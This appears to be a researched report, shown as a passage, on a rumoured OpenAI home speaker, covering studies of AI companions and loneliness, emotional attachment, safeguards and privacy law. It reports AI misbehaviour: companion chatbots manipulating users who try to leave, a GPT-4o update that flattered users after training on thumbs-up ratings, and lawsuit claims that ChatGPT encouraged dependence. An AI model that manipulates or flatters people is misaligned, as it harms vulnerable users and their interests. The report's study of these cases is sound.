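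The MIT and OpenAI trial found no clear sign that an engaging voice drew more emotion from users. Kirk's trial suggests that personality does matter, and it is the better guide on this question because it was larger, controlled the dose more precisely and measured attachment directly.

In November 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provided the missing comparison with people who use no AI at all. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and blocked their access to more than thirty AI assistants, for two weeks in one group and for a single day in the other.

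The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 of a standard deviation, a tiny difference comparable to about seven millimetres in men's average height. The two-week group also met more people in person and felt better supported, but their mood and general well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after the blocking ended, the loneliness gap was 0.16 of a standard deviation among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

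These participants were not looking for a companion. About 84% used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection. When people in the two-week group described how their social lives had changed, about 8% of the answers mentioned asking friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked an AI. Many small exchanges like these may together affect a person's social life. People inside OpenAI reportedly see the speaker as a computer for busy people, but this trial suggests that even purely practical help can leave its users with less company.

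Everybody in the trial knew which group they were in, and they reported their own loneliness and social contact. They had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial left out people who couldn't bear to stop. The amount of time people had spent with AI each day made no difference to how much they gained from the break, which complicates the theory that heavy use causes the harm. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more.

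Evidence over a full year comes from a survey rather than a randomised trial. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people helped to explain the link. The analysis adjusted for the 63% who didn't return. But without random assignment, the study can't establish that companionship caused the lower well-being, a limitation it shares with the figures on heavy use.

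### When the user says goodbye

Some companies may also be making their products hard to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas's team had a GPT model pose as a user on six companion apps, including Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz. After four replies from the chatbot, the model sent an ordinary farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app, and two people checked them for emotional manipulation.

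More than a third of the chatbots' replies to a goodbye were manipulative. Some implied that the chatbot would be hurt if the user left. Others pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye. This happened after only four exchanges, so the chatbots were not responding to a long friendship. In follow-up experiments with people, participants engaged up to 14 times as much after a manipulative farewell as after a neutral one. They stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

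These were companion apps, and nothing reported about OpenAI's speaker suggests that it would behave this way. But a speaker could do it in other ways, such as starting a new conversation ten minutes after Maya had ended the last one. It could also say nothing and hang its head as she left the room, a gesture Apple's lamp made in conversation.

### Who is most at risk, and who may gain?

Isolated people, who have the strongest reason to want an AI companion, seem to fare worst with one. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research from Diyi Yang's laboratory in which people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. The companions may have lowered their well-being, or the people in the most distress may have been the ones who sought support. In the MIT and OpenAI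 trial, too, people who were lonelier at the start had more emotional conversations.

But somebody with few friends has less human contact to lose. In De Freitas's experiment, people who did nothing for 15 minutes became about five points lonelier. If Maya's housebound aunt would otherwise spend the evening that way, a chatbot could be an improvement, though a visit or a phone call would probably be better. A warm voice may also help some people. In the month-long trial, among those who already had high emotional dependence or problematic use, the engaging voice reduced both more than text did.

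The largest gap in the evidence is research on teenagers. All the trials above studied adults or university students. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers have used AI companions, and several lawsuits concern the deaths of young users. Adolescents are still learning how to make friends and settle quarrels, so time with a companion that never quarrels could plausibly harm them more than it would harm a 40-year-old. These trials can't show whether it does.

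People can also end up with an AI companion without looking for one. In a survey before the British trial, a third of adults said they had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general products such as ChatGPT. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) discusses an OpenAI study of people who at first preferred humans for emotional support. After a month of routine conversation with a general-purpose AI, without any prompt to seek support from it, their preference had moved meaningfully towards AI. People who buy a speaker for recipes and reminders could come to confide in it in the same way.

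### What would be different about a device in the home?

Participants in the trials all had to open an app, and they were mostly asked to use it for 5 to 15 minutes a day, at a time they chose. OpenAI's speaker would be in the room all day, and none of the trials has tested that much exposure. It could strengthen the effects, or people could stop noticing the device, as they do with a radio.

The speaker would also start conversations. De Freitas's chatbot greeted its users and checked on them when they went quiet, but only within a session they had opened. The companion robot ElliQ speaks first, and its maker has reported encouraging figures on loneliness, but without a comparison group. Nobody has randomly assigned people to a companion that speaks first or one that waits. Such a trial would show whether unprompted remarks comfort people, annoy them or make them more dependent.

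Kirk and colleagues tested one kind of memory by letting some models use a person's earlier conversations and withholding them from others. This made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the models. OpenAI's speaker would reportedly know much more about its user, from emails and from what its camera sees. A companion that can ask about a clinic appointment it saw in an email may affect people differently from one that only remembers past conversations.

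A screenless device might also replace something worse, such as time on a phone. In about 9% of the answers in Zhao's trial, people said their social lives had improved because spending less time on their devices gave them more free time or fewer distractions. If the speaker kept Maya off her phone in the evenings, she might talk more to Tom, and Altman's promise of something calmer than a phone would be partly true. If she used her phone as much as before, the speaker would be one more thing competing for her attention. By Tappin's standard, the device would be good for her in the first case and perhaps bad in the second, even though it behaved the same way in both.

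These chatbot studies also measured people one at a time and, as far as the researchers knew, alone with a screen, while a household speaker talks in front of everybody. When Maya's nephew asks why the sky is blue, the speaker could answer before she has thought of a reply, which would remove the kind of small exchange that Zhao's participants went back to having. Or the whole table could start arguing with its answer. The studies don't help predict which would happen more often.

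## How has OpenAI dealt with people who grow attached to ChatGPT?

OpenAI first saw people becoming attached to ChatGPT in 2024, while testing GPT-4o, a model that could speak aloud. One user told the model, "This is our last day together." In a report that summer, the company warned of emotional reliance, or depending on an AI system for comfort or company to a degree that may harm the user. OpenAI explained that completing tasks while remembering details about a person makes the product both compelling and easy to depend on (quoted in AllSides, 2024). Its speaker would reportedly also complete tasks and remember details about the user.

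### The update that flattered people

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered or agreed with users at the expense of truth or their interests. The model also fuelled people's anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

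OpenAI blamed the signals it used in training. In the last stage of training, the company gives a model prompts, scores the answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. This update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

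An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Maya tells ChatGPT that she is about to resign by angry email. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on expected thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and thumbs-up for the rest, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If each counts for half, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65, so training can produce a flattering model even if nobody wants one.

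Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The launch process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and promised to block future launches over personality problems even when trials with users go well. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

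That second promise matters more for a companion than for a search tool. In the British trial of warm and cold models, people found warmth appealing before they grew attached, so a short user test would favour a warm speaker and miss most of the harm. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Removing GPT-4o, twice

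When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. Altman wrote on X that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier technology, and that suddenly withdrawing models they depended on had been a mistake.

OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported more bluntly that some people had grown attached to a model known for pleasing them. OpenAI used the feedback to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

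OpenAI handled the final retirement of GPT-4o more carefully. It announced the retirement on 29 January 2026, 15 days ahead, and acknowledged that it would frustrate some users. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, though outside developers could still build it into their own products.

The company justified the decision partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, or 100,000 people in every 100 million. This percentage is a poor measure of attachment because OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers, so most users could not choose it.

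OpenAI also retired GPT-5.1, which it had designed partly for people who missed GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. That was 26 days after GPT-4o left and about four months after GPT-5.1's release. At that pace, someone who kept a speaker for five years could go through a dozen or more models. OpenAI could keep the speaker's voice and manner constant through these changes, but it has not said whether it would try.

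### How many people show signs of attachment?

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of emotional reliance or a mental health crisis. It wrote detailed definitions of each problem, had outside clinicians review them, and searched ChatGPT conversations for matching signs.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the results as percentages. Altman said in the month it was published that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% of them is about 1.2 million people.

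| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 0.03% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. The figures also cover only a single week. If different people show signs in different weeks, the number affected over a year would be higher.

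Rare problems are hard to count. Suppose 1,000 people in every million are attached to ChatGPT. A detector that finds 800 of them and wrongly flags 700 of the other 999,000 would report 1,500 people, or 0.15%. Nearly half its flags would be false, even though it would correctly classify 99.9% of the people who aren't attached. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off but doesn't give its error rates, so the true numbers could be noticeably higher or lower than its estimates.

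None of this shows that ChatGPT caused the distress, since many of its hundreds of millions of users will have a crisis in any given week for other reasons. But the estimates show that a small flaw in the model's replies could affect many people in distress.

### Did the replies improve?

OpenAI published the estimates along with an improved version of GPT-5. More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal answers, rating replies or giving advice. The company measured the improvement in three ways.

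| Topic | Fall in poor replies, real conversations | Fall in poor replies, rated by clinicians | Automated test score, before | Automated test score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% | 97% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% | 92% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI gives more precise automated scores. It reports that the score for emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976, which means the failure rate fell by about 95%.

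The clinicians therefore found less than half the improvement that the automated test did. Their weaker baseline, GPT-4o, should have made the improvement look larger, since OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5 was better at avoiding unhealthy reliance. The clinicians may have rated harder conversations, or the automated test may reward replies that fit OpenAI's definitions but that a psychologist would dislike. The clinicians themselves agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The model very likely improved, but the clinicians' 42% is a safer guide to how much than the automated test's 95%.

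One sample reply shows why experts might disagree. It responds to a user who says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The reply is that the AI is there to add to what people offer, not replace them, and that the user deserves connection with others too. It also includes a promise to be available at any time and ends with a question about what makes talking to the AI easier. A clinician could reasonably praise the message about human connection but object to the invitation to keep talking.

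OpenAI admitted in 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards become less reliable in long conversations. In October of that year, it reported over 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations about self-harm. It has since introduced safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risks that only become clear over time. OpenAI says these cover self-harm and harm to others. Emotional reliance also builds up gradually, so its omission is a serious gap for a device meant to keep people company for years.

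Of the later results, GPT-Live's are the most relevant to the speaker. It did no better than the older voice mode on emotional reliance in real recordings. The tests differ too much to compare this result directly with GPT-5's score of 0.976, but it gives no reason to assume that the progress in text carried over fully to speech.

### What OpenAI's rules ask of the model

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition has the clearest rules about relationships, under the heading "Respect real-world ties". Under these rules, which users can't switch off, the model should support a user's connections to the wider world even if the user regards it as a companion. It may not escalate emotional closeness, for instance by flirting first, or enter a relationship that undermines someone's capacity or desire for human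 contact.

If someone says they feel lonely tonight, a good reply under that edition is to sympathize and ask what would help, while a bad one is to say the model wishes it could hold them and that talking to them makes it happy.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the rules on real-world ties have probably survived, at least in substance.

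According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty requires the model to be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is unsure of. By that standard, the speaker should never let Maya believe it is a person. It also shouldn't tell her that it was lonely while she was at work, because OpenAI has no good reason to think it was.

The model should support human agency by helping people understand their options and make their own decisions. It should act with care by following social norms and considering everyone its actions affect, which in a shared kitchen would include Tom and any visitors.

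Respecting people's choices can conflict with protecting them from relying on the speaker too much. Suppose Maya decides to skip a friend's party and talk to the speaker instead. Under the new Spec, the model may point out that she might regret this, but it shouldn't substitute that prediction for her decision. OpenAI regards overriding people for their own good as a danger in itself. So if Maya says she has thought about it and would rather stay in, the speaker should probably keep her company. That is defensible for one evening, but it would be worrying if she made the same choice every week.

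The update also removed most of OpenAI's detailed guidance on style, leaving the model to adapt to each person's preferences. Mowshowitz objects that some of the deleted passages, on kindness and loving humanity, were about more than style. Adapting this way poses a further difficulty for a companion, because many people prefer the kind of warm manner that strengthened attachment in the British trial.

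However, Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also says it intends not to optimise replies for revenue, or for time spent in its products that doesn't benefit the user. Both are aims, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

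### A companion, but what kind?

The Spec would allow a friendly speaker, but the humanlike companion that Bloomberg's sources described comes close to its limits. In the examples given with the 2025 rule against escalating closeness, the user speaks first and the model answers in words. If the speaker turned towards Maya when she came in and asked her about a sad email, it would be starting the conversation, partly by gesture. OpenAI would have to decide when such familiarity becomes "undue", the rule's word.

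The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Ive had not settled the device's personality. A person close to the project said it had to be helpful without being too sycophantic or too blunt, and had to stop talking at the right time. Another source described the aim as a friend who is a computer but not a "weird AI girlfriend". Both sources were anonymous, and the project may have changed a good deal since.

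In public, Ive has talked more about how people feel than about friendship. At OpenAI's developer conference that month, he said he wanted the devices to make people happier and more peaceful, and less anxious and disconnected. A week later, Altman wrote in a post that ChatGPT should act like a friend if a user wants that, but not because OpenAI is trying to maximise usage.

Altman's condition makes sense for an app with a settings menu, but it is harder to meet with a speaker whose lifelike character is part of the product. Maya may have bought the speaker for that character, while Tom would get the same humanlike companion in his kitchen without having asked for one. The device would more easily satisfy the Spec's rules on agency if it started out plain and let each person choose more warmth.

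### What the lawsuits allege

Families and state governments have accused OpenAI of encouraging people to grow attached to ChatGPT and failing to protect them from the results. No court had ruled on these claims by early December 2026.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits, filed in November 2025, allege that the company released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings about sycophancy.

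Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026. On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI also faced dozens of private suits by then. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused ChatGPT of coaching people to kill themselves while "pretending to be their fake friend".

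The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. They also allege that it reinforces delusions and gives dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI misled consumers about the risks. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

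OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep adding safeguards with the help of experts. It pointed to parental controls and break reminders, and said it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

The April 2025 episode gives some support to the claim about agreeableness, since OpenAI concluded that user feedback had made the model more agreeable. But it doesn't show that the company meant to make people dependent. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and its explanation suggests that it tested the update poorly. The claim about simulated compassion could be a bigger problem for the speaker, because a humanlike manner is reportedly one of its selling points.

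### Would the safeguards work on a speaker?

Most of ChatGPT's protections rely on one person being signed in to one account and looking at a screen. A speaker in a shared kitchen would weaken each of them.

Sharing the speaker would weaken age checks most. By January 2026 OpenAI had introduced age prediction in most markets. It estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as how and when they use the account. In August OpenAI added ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards and parental controls. If Maya's 12-year-old nephew came to stay and made 10 of the household's 50 daily requests on her account, the account would still look like an adult's, so he would get the adult version. OpenAI could judge age from each voice or from the camera, but it would have to do so within a sentence or two. The safest rule would be to treat any unrecognised voice as a child's, which would irritate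 adult guests but do them little harm.

Crisis referrals would carry over more easily, since a device can read out a helpline number. But everyone nearby would hear it, and the person may be hiding their distress from the people they live with. Others would also hear false alarms. If the system wrongly detected a crisis in one of every 1,000 requests, a household making 50 requests a day would hear an unneeded referral about every 20 days. A gentler design would ask whether the person wanted to talk somewhere private, then send the number to their phone.

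OpenAI would also need to reconsider what happens when a conversation goes badly. GPT-Live's safety system can end a call, but under the 2025 Spec, the model was never to quit a discussion about mental health. A phone can keep written sources of help on the screen after the voice stops, which a screenless speaker couldn't do.

ChatGPT's break reminders appear during long sessions, but people may use a speaker only in short conversations. Twenty conversations of three minutes add up to an hour a day without triggering a reminder. To catch this, the device would have to recognise who is talking and keep a daily total for each person, including the conversations it started itself. Once somebody had talked to it for an hour, it could wait for them to speak first for the rest of the day, except when it had an urgent warning.

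The 2025 Spec already covers one such warning. If a user on camera walks away from food on a lit stove, the model should stay silent at first and speak up when black smoke appears. Maya would probably want an earlier warning about her milk.

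## What could the device record, and who could obtain it?

To give warnings without being asked, the speaker would have to watch or listen for more than a wake word. The Information reported that it would recognise objects in view and follow nearby conversations (cited in Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI’s First AI Device Could Be a Smart Speaker*). A source told the Financial Times in October 2025 that the device would always be on and would not wait for a prompt.

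OpenAI has not published a privacy policy for the device. Its policies for ChatGPT show how it treats similar data now, though it could write different rules for a product that sits in people's homes.

### One evening's data

Suppose a friend comes to dinner and talks about her divorce while Maya cooks. Maya's 12-year-old nephew is doing his homework at the table. Maya asks the speaker for a recipe, and later carries it to her bedroom to play music.

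| Step | What would happen to the evening's data | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A camera, microphones and other sensors take in the kitchen, then the bedroom | Reported |
| Interpreting | The device follows the talk about the divorce and recognises faces | Reported in February 2026, but not in the accounts of Bloomberg's later reports |
| Processing at home | A small program detects when someone wants the device; others might match faces or transcribe speech | Unknown |
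| Sending a request | Maya's question, and any talk behind it, goes to OpenAI's servers | Inferred from ChatGPT |
| Sending anything else | Sound or pictures leave the house when nobody is using the speaker | Unknown |
| Storing | OpenAI keeps the sound for 30 days, and the transcript until Maya deletes it | Inferred from ChatGPT |
| Remembering | The device learns about Maya | Reported, but whether it would also remember her friend is unknown |
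| Reading | Maya can read the transcript; OpenAI, its contractors, police or a court might obtain it | Inferred from ChatGPT |

The most important unknown is whether the device would send any data between requests. Storage costs wouldn't prevent it. Matthias Mehl and colleagues (2007) estimated that university students speak about 16,000 words a day. At six bytes a word, a transcript of everything one person said in a year would be about 35 megabytes, roughly the size of ten phone photographs.

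OpenAI already handles recordings differently across its services, as its *Voice Dictation*, *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode* and help page on voice show. DuckDuckGo's voice chat in Duck.ai also runs on an OpenAI model, but *Is Duck.ai voice chat and dictation private?* describes stricter terms.

| Service | What happens to the sound |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's Live voice mode | OpenAI keeps it for 30 days |
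| Dictation in ChatGPT | OpenAI keeps it for as long as the chat remains in the user's history |
| Record mode, for meetings | OpenAI deletes it immediately after transcription |
| Duck.ai voice chat | Neither company stores it after the chat ends |

OpenAI can therefore run a live voice service without keeping recordings. In record mode, however, the transcript and summary remain after the audio is deleted. In Maya's kitchen, they would contain everything her friend said about the divorce.

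How OpenAI would handle any video from the device is harder to predict. OpenAI keeps video clips from Advanced Voice Mode for 30 days, but it will retire that mode on 11 December 2026, and Live doesn't accept video.

OpenAI has not said whether it would train models on data from the device. In ChatGPT, it trains on voice and video clips only if the user chooses to share them, and its staff may review the shared clips. It may train on transcripts if a more general setting, "Improve the model for everyone", is on. The account holder makes those choices, so Maya's settings would also cover her friend's words. If Maya later stopped sharing, OpenAI could keep using clips it had already separated from her account.

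### Who could read it?

Of the people who could obtain what the device records, those nearest to it may matter most. Anyone who could open Maya's chat history, including Tom if they shared an account, could read what her friend said.

OpenAI monitors content for fraud and misuse, and suppliers such as hosting and customer service firms process data for it, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026). If OpenAI sold part of its business, personal data could pass to the buyer.

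OpenAI (2025) requires valid legal process, such as a court order, before the company discloses user data to police in the United States. The privacy policy gives OpenAI more discretion to share data on its own initiative, for example to protect the public or if it decides that someone has broken its terms. Police have already sought recordings from a smart speaker, obtaining a warrant for data from an Amazon Echo after a man died at a house in Arkansas in 2015. Amazon resisted, then handed over the recordings in 2017 when the suspect agreed. Prosecutors later dropped the charge.

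Private lawsuits can reach further because they can affect people who have nothing to do with the dispute. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of copying. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI, which objected unsuccessfully, to preserve ChatGPT's output, including chats that users had deleted. The order covered most consumer accounts but not business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise.

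OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the chats it had already set aside. In a separate order that November, the judge required OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a higher judge upheld that order in January 2026. Removing names protects people less when a chat describes something like their divorce in detail.

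### Why so much goes to servers

A voice model with seven billion parameters, about the size of Moshi, needs 3.5 gigabytes of memory to run if each parameter takes up 4 bits. A good phone can hold that, but the chip has to read nearly all of it again for every 80-millisecond frame, or 12.5 times a second, which comes to about 44 gigabytes a second. If moving each bit takes 5 picojoules, a plausible figure for phone memory, these reads use about 1.8 watts. That would drain a 10-watt-hour battery in under six hours, not counting the power used by the calculations, the camera or the loudspeaker.

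A model with a trillion parameters would need 500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, far more than a battery-powered speaker could hold. A server can hold the model and advance many people's conversations each time it reads the parameters.

Smaller jobs don't need a server. Apple's phones have matched faces locally since 2017. Google's Gemma 3n, an open model released in 2025, takes in text, sound and images and can run in about 2 gigabytes of memory. A speaker could plausibly detect boiling milk or transcribe a request without sending a recording anywhere. It would still need the internet for web searches, and probably for hard questions and ChatGPT's memory.

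Altman has talked about a device that would "someday" run much more capable models locally. The technology writer M.G. Siegler took Altman's mention of GPT-5 and GPT-6 as a hint that this might not be far off. Siegler suggested that local processing would help with privacy, though the device he imagined was also always recording.

A company can remove a privacy feature from a speaker after selling it. Owners of three Echo models in the United States could once have the device turn their speech into text, so that only the text went to Amazon. Amazon withdrew this option on 28 March 2025, explaining that Alexa's new generative AI features relied on the company's servers. It said that fewer than 0.03% of customers used the option.

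### What earlier assistants did with recordings

In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default, and of keeping transcripts after parents had asked it to delete the recordings. The FTC argued that the recordings were valuable for training because children speak differently from adults. Amazon denied breaking the law but paid $25 million. It also had to delete some of the data and stop using it to improve its products.

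The FTC announced a case against Ring, Amazon's home camera company, on the same day. The agency alleged that one Ring employee had watched thousands of videos of women in their bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. The Ring case is the more worrying precedent for OpenAI's device, which has a camera and can be carried into a bedroom.

Apple and Google faced lawsuits over assistants that activated by mistake. In 2019 the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings from a contractor who reviewed them. In 153 of them, about 15%, nobody had deliberately activated the assistant. The share among all recordings may differ, because reviewers may not have received a typical sample. The Guardian reported the same year that Apple's contractors had also heard private conversations that Siri recorded by accident.

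Apple agreed to settle for $95 million, with payments of up to $20 a device, and Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million. Both denied wrongdoing. Apple's settlement equaled about nine hours of its profit, so it was a weak deterrent. Bad publicity seems to have influenced Apple more. Within weeks of the Guardian report, the company had stopped keeping Siri recordings by default and promised that only its own employees would review those that users chose to share.

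If OpenAI's speaker really did follow nearby conversations, it would hear people who weren't talking to it as part of its normal operation. An ordinary speaker does this by mistake, when something other than its wake word activates it.

### Guests who never agreed

US federal law generally allows someone to record a conversation if one participant consents. About a dozen states, including California and Illinois, generally require everyone's consent when the conversation is private. Maya consents when she asks the speaker for a recipe. If she leaves the room and her friend phones a sister, neither the friend nor the sister has agreed to be recorded, though a court might infer consent if the friend knew the device was listening and kept talking. These laws mostly punish intentional recording, so a company can defend a false wake-up as an accident, but it would struggle to use that defense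 for a feature meant to follow conversations.

Recognising faces raises separate legal problems. Built In suggests the reported feature may be meant to secure payments. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to inform people in writing and get their written consent before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it broke the law intentionally or recklessly. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under this law over photo tagging.

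Whether the law applies could depend on where the face data is stored. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court rejected a claim against Face ID because the data stayed on users' devices, under their control. OpenAI could rely on that reasoning if the speaker kept Maya's face data on the device and she had switched the feature on. If the speaker sent the data to a server, OpenAI would probably need her written consent.

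Maya's friend is in a different position, because the device would have to measure her face to tell that she wasn't Maya. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that Illinois's biometric privacy law did not cover face data from people without Facebook accounts, since Facebook couldn't use that data to identify them. The law might not cover a speaker that compared the friend's face with Maya's and then discarded the data, for the same reason. It probably would apply if the speaker stored the data and could later recognize her as the friend who came on Friday. Google avoids the problem by not offering familiar-face recognition on its Nest cameras in Illinois.

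European law would be harder to satisfy. The General Data Protection Regulation exempts purely household activity, which may protect Maya, but it doesn't exempt the company processing the data. Using someone's face or voice to identify them usually requires their explicit consent. In 2021 Europe's data protection regulators advised that voice assistants should start biometric recognition only when a user asks, and not analyse every voice they pick up. A speaker that constantly checked who was in the room would go against that advice. OpenAI already has a separate Europe privacy policy (2026), and could sell the device in Europe without facial recognition.

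### A child at the table

OpenAI doesn't intend its services for children under 13 and says it does not knowingly collect their data. That position is workable for an app with an account, but much harder to maintain for a speaker in a kitchen where a 12-year-old is doing his homework.

The US children's privacy rule applies to services aimed at children under 13 and to companies that actually know they are collecting data from a child under 13. Both need a parent's verifiable consent. The FTC amended the rule in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rule now explicitly covers voiceprints and face templates, and bans keeping children's data indefinitely. Companies also need a parent's separate consent to disclose a child's data to others, unless the service depends on the disclosure. The FTC said that disclosing data to train AI would not qualify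 for this exception.

The rule lets a company process a child's spoken request without consent if it collects only the sound, uses it only to answer and deletes it immediately. This exception would not cover ChatGPT's 30-day storage or a request that came with video of the child.

This complicates the age checks the speaker might use. If it worked out from the nephew's voice that he was 12, it could give him safer answers. But OpenAI might then have actual knowledge that he was a child, and would need a parent's consent. Maya is his aunt, so she couldn't necessarily give it. This rule might leave a company legally better off for not checking a user's age, which it shouldn't do.

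### The critics' case, and advertising

The critics' best argument is that the device's main benefit and main risk come from the same data. Altman has said it could eventually know what a user has "thought about, read, said", as quoted in CE Pro's *OpenAI Reveals Progress on Minimal, Context-Aware Device With Potential Industry Implications*. A device that knew all this could save its user a lot of trouble, but anyone who obtained the data would learn nearly as much about that person. TechRadar's *Sam Altman wants his AI device to feel like sitting in the most beautiful cabin by a lake* argues that the calm Altman promises depends on constant observation and on users trusting the company never to use what it learns against them.

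Owners would have to trust OpenAI for as long as the device lasts, through changes in the company's management, policies and business model. Advertising is one recent change. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and had launched them in five more countries, including Britain and Japan, by 11 August, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads appear on the free plan and the cheap Go plan.

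OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers never see people's chats or memories. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. But OpenAI itself may use past chats and memories to choose ads if personalisation is on, according to its *Ads in ChatGPT*.

OpenAI hasn't said whether the speaker would carry ads or share its memory with that system. The current ad format, a labelled box below the answer, needs a screen. But if the speaker and the app shared a memory, something Tom said in the kitchen could affect the ads on his phone. OpenAI says a conversation about recipes might bring up an ad for meal kits, but it keeps ads away from conversations about health. Tom's request for low-salt recipes could belong to either category. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, questions whether a language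 model can reliably tell which of billions of personal questions are sensitive.

### What the safeguards leave out

The critics' case is weaker against a device that collects little. OpenAI could process most of what the speaker senses on the device and send only direct requests to its servers. It could also add switches that turn the sensors off and lights that show when they are on, and delete recordings as soon as it had used them. Companies already do each of these things in at least one product.

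A switch that cuts power to the microphones and camera gives the strongest protection because software can't override it, but it protects people only while the power is off. Cutting the power also disables the unprompted help that is reportedly a reason to buy the device, so many owners would probably leave the microphones and camera on. A lens cover would at least let guests see that the camera was blocked. The speaker's moving parts could provide one, though nobody has reported that they will.

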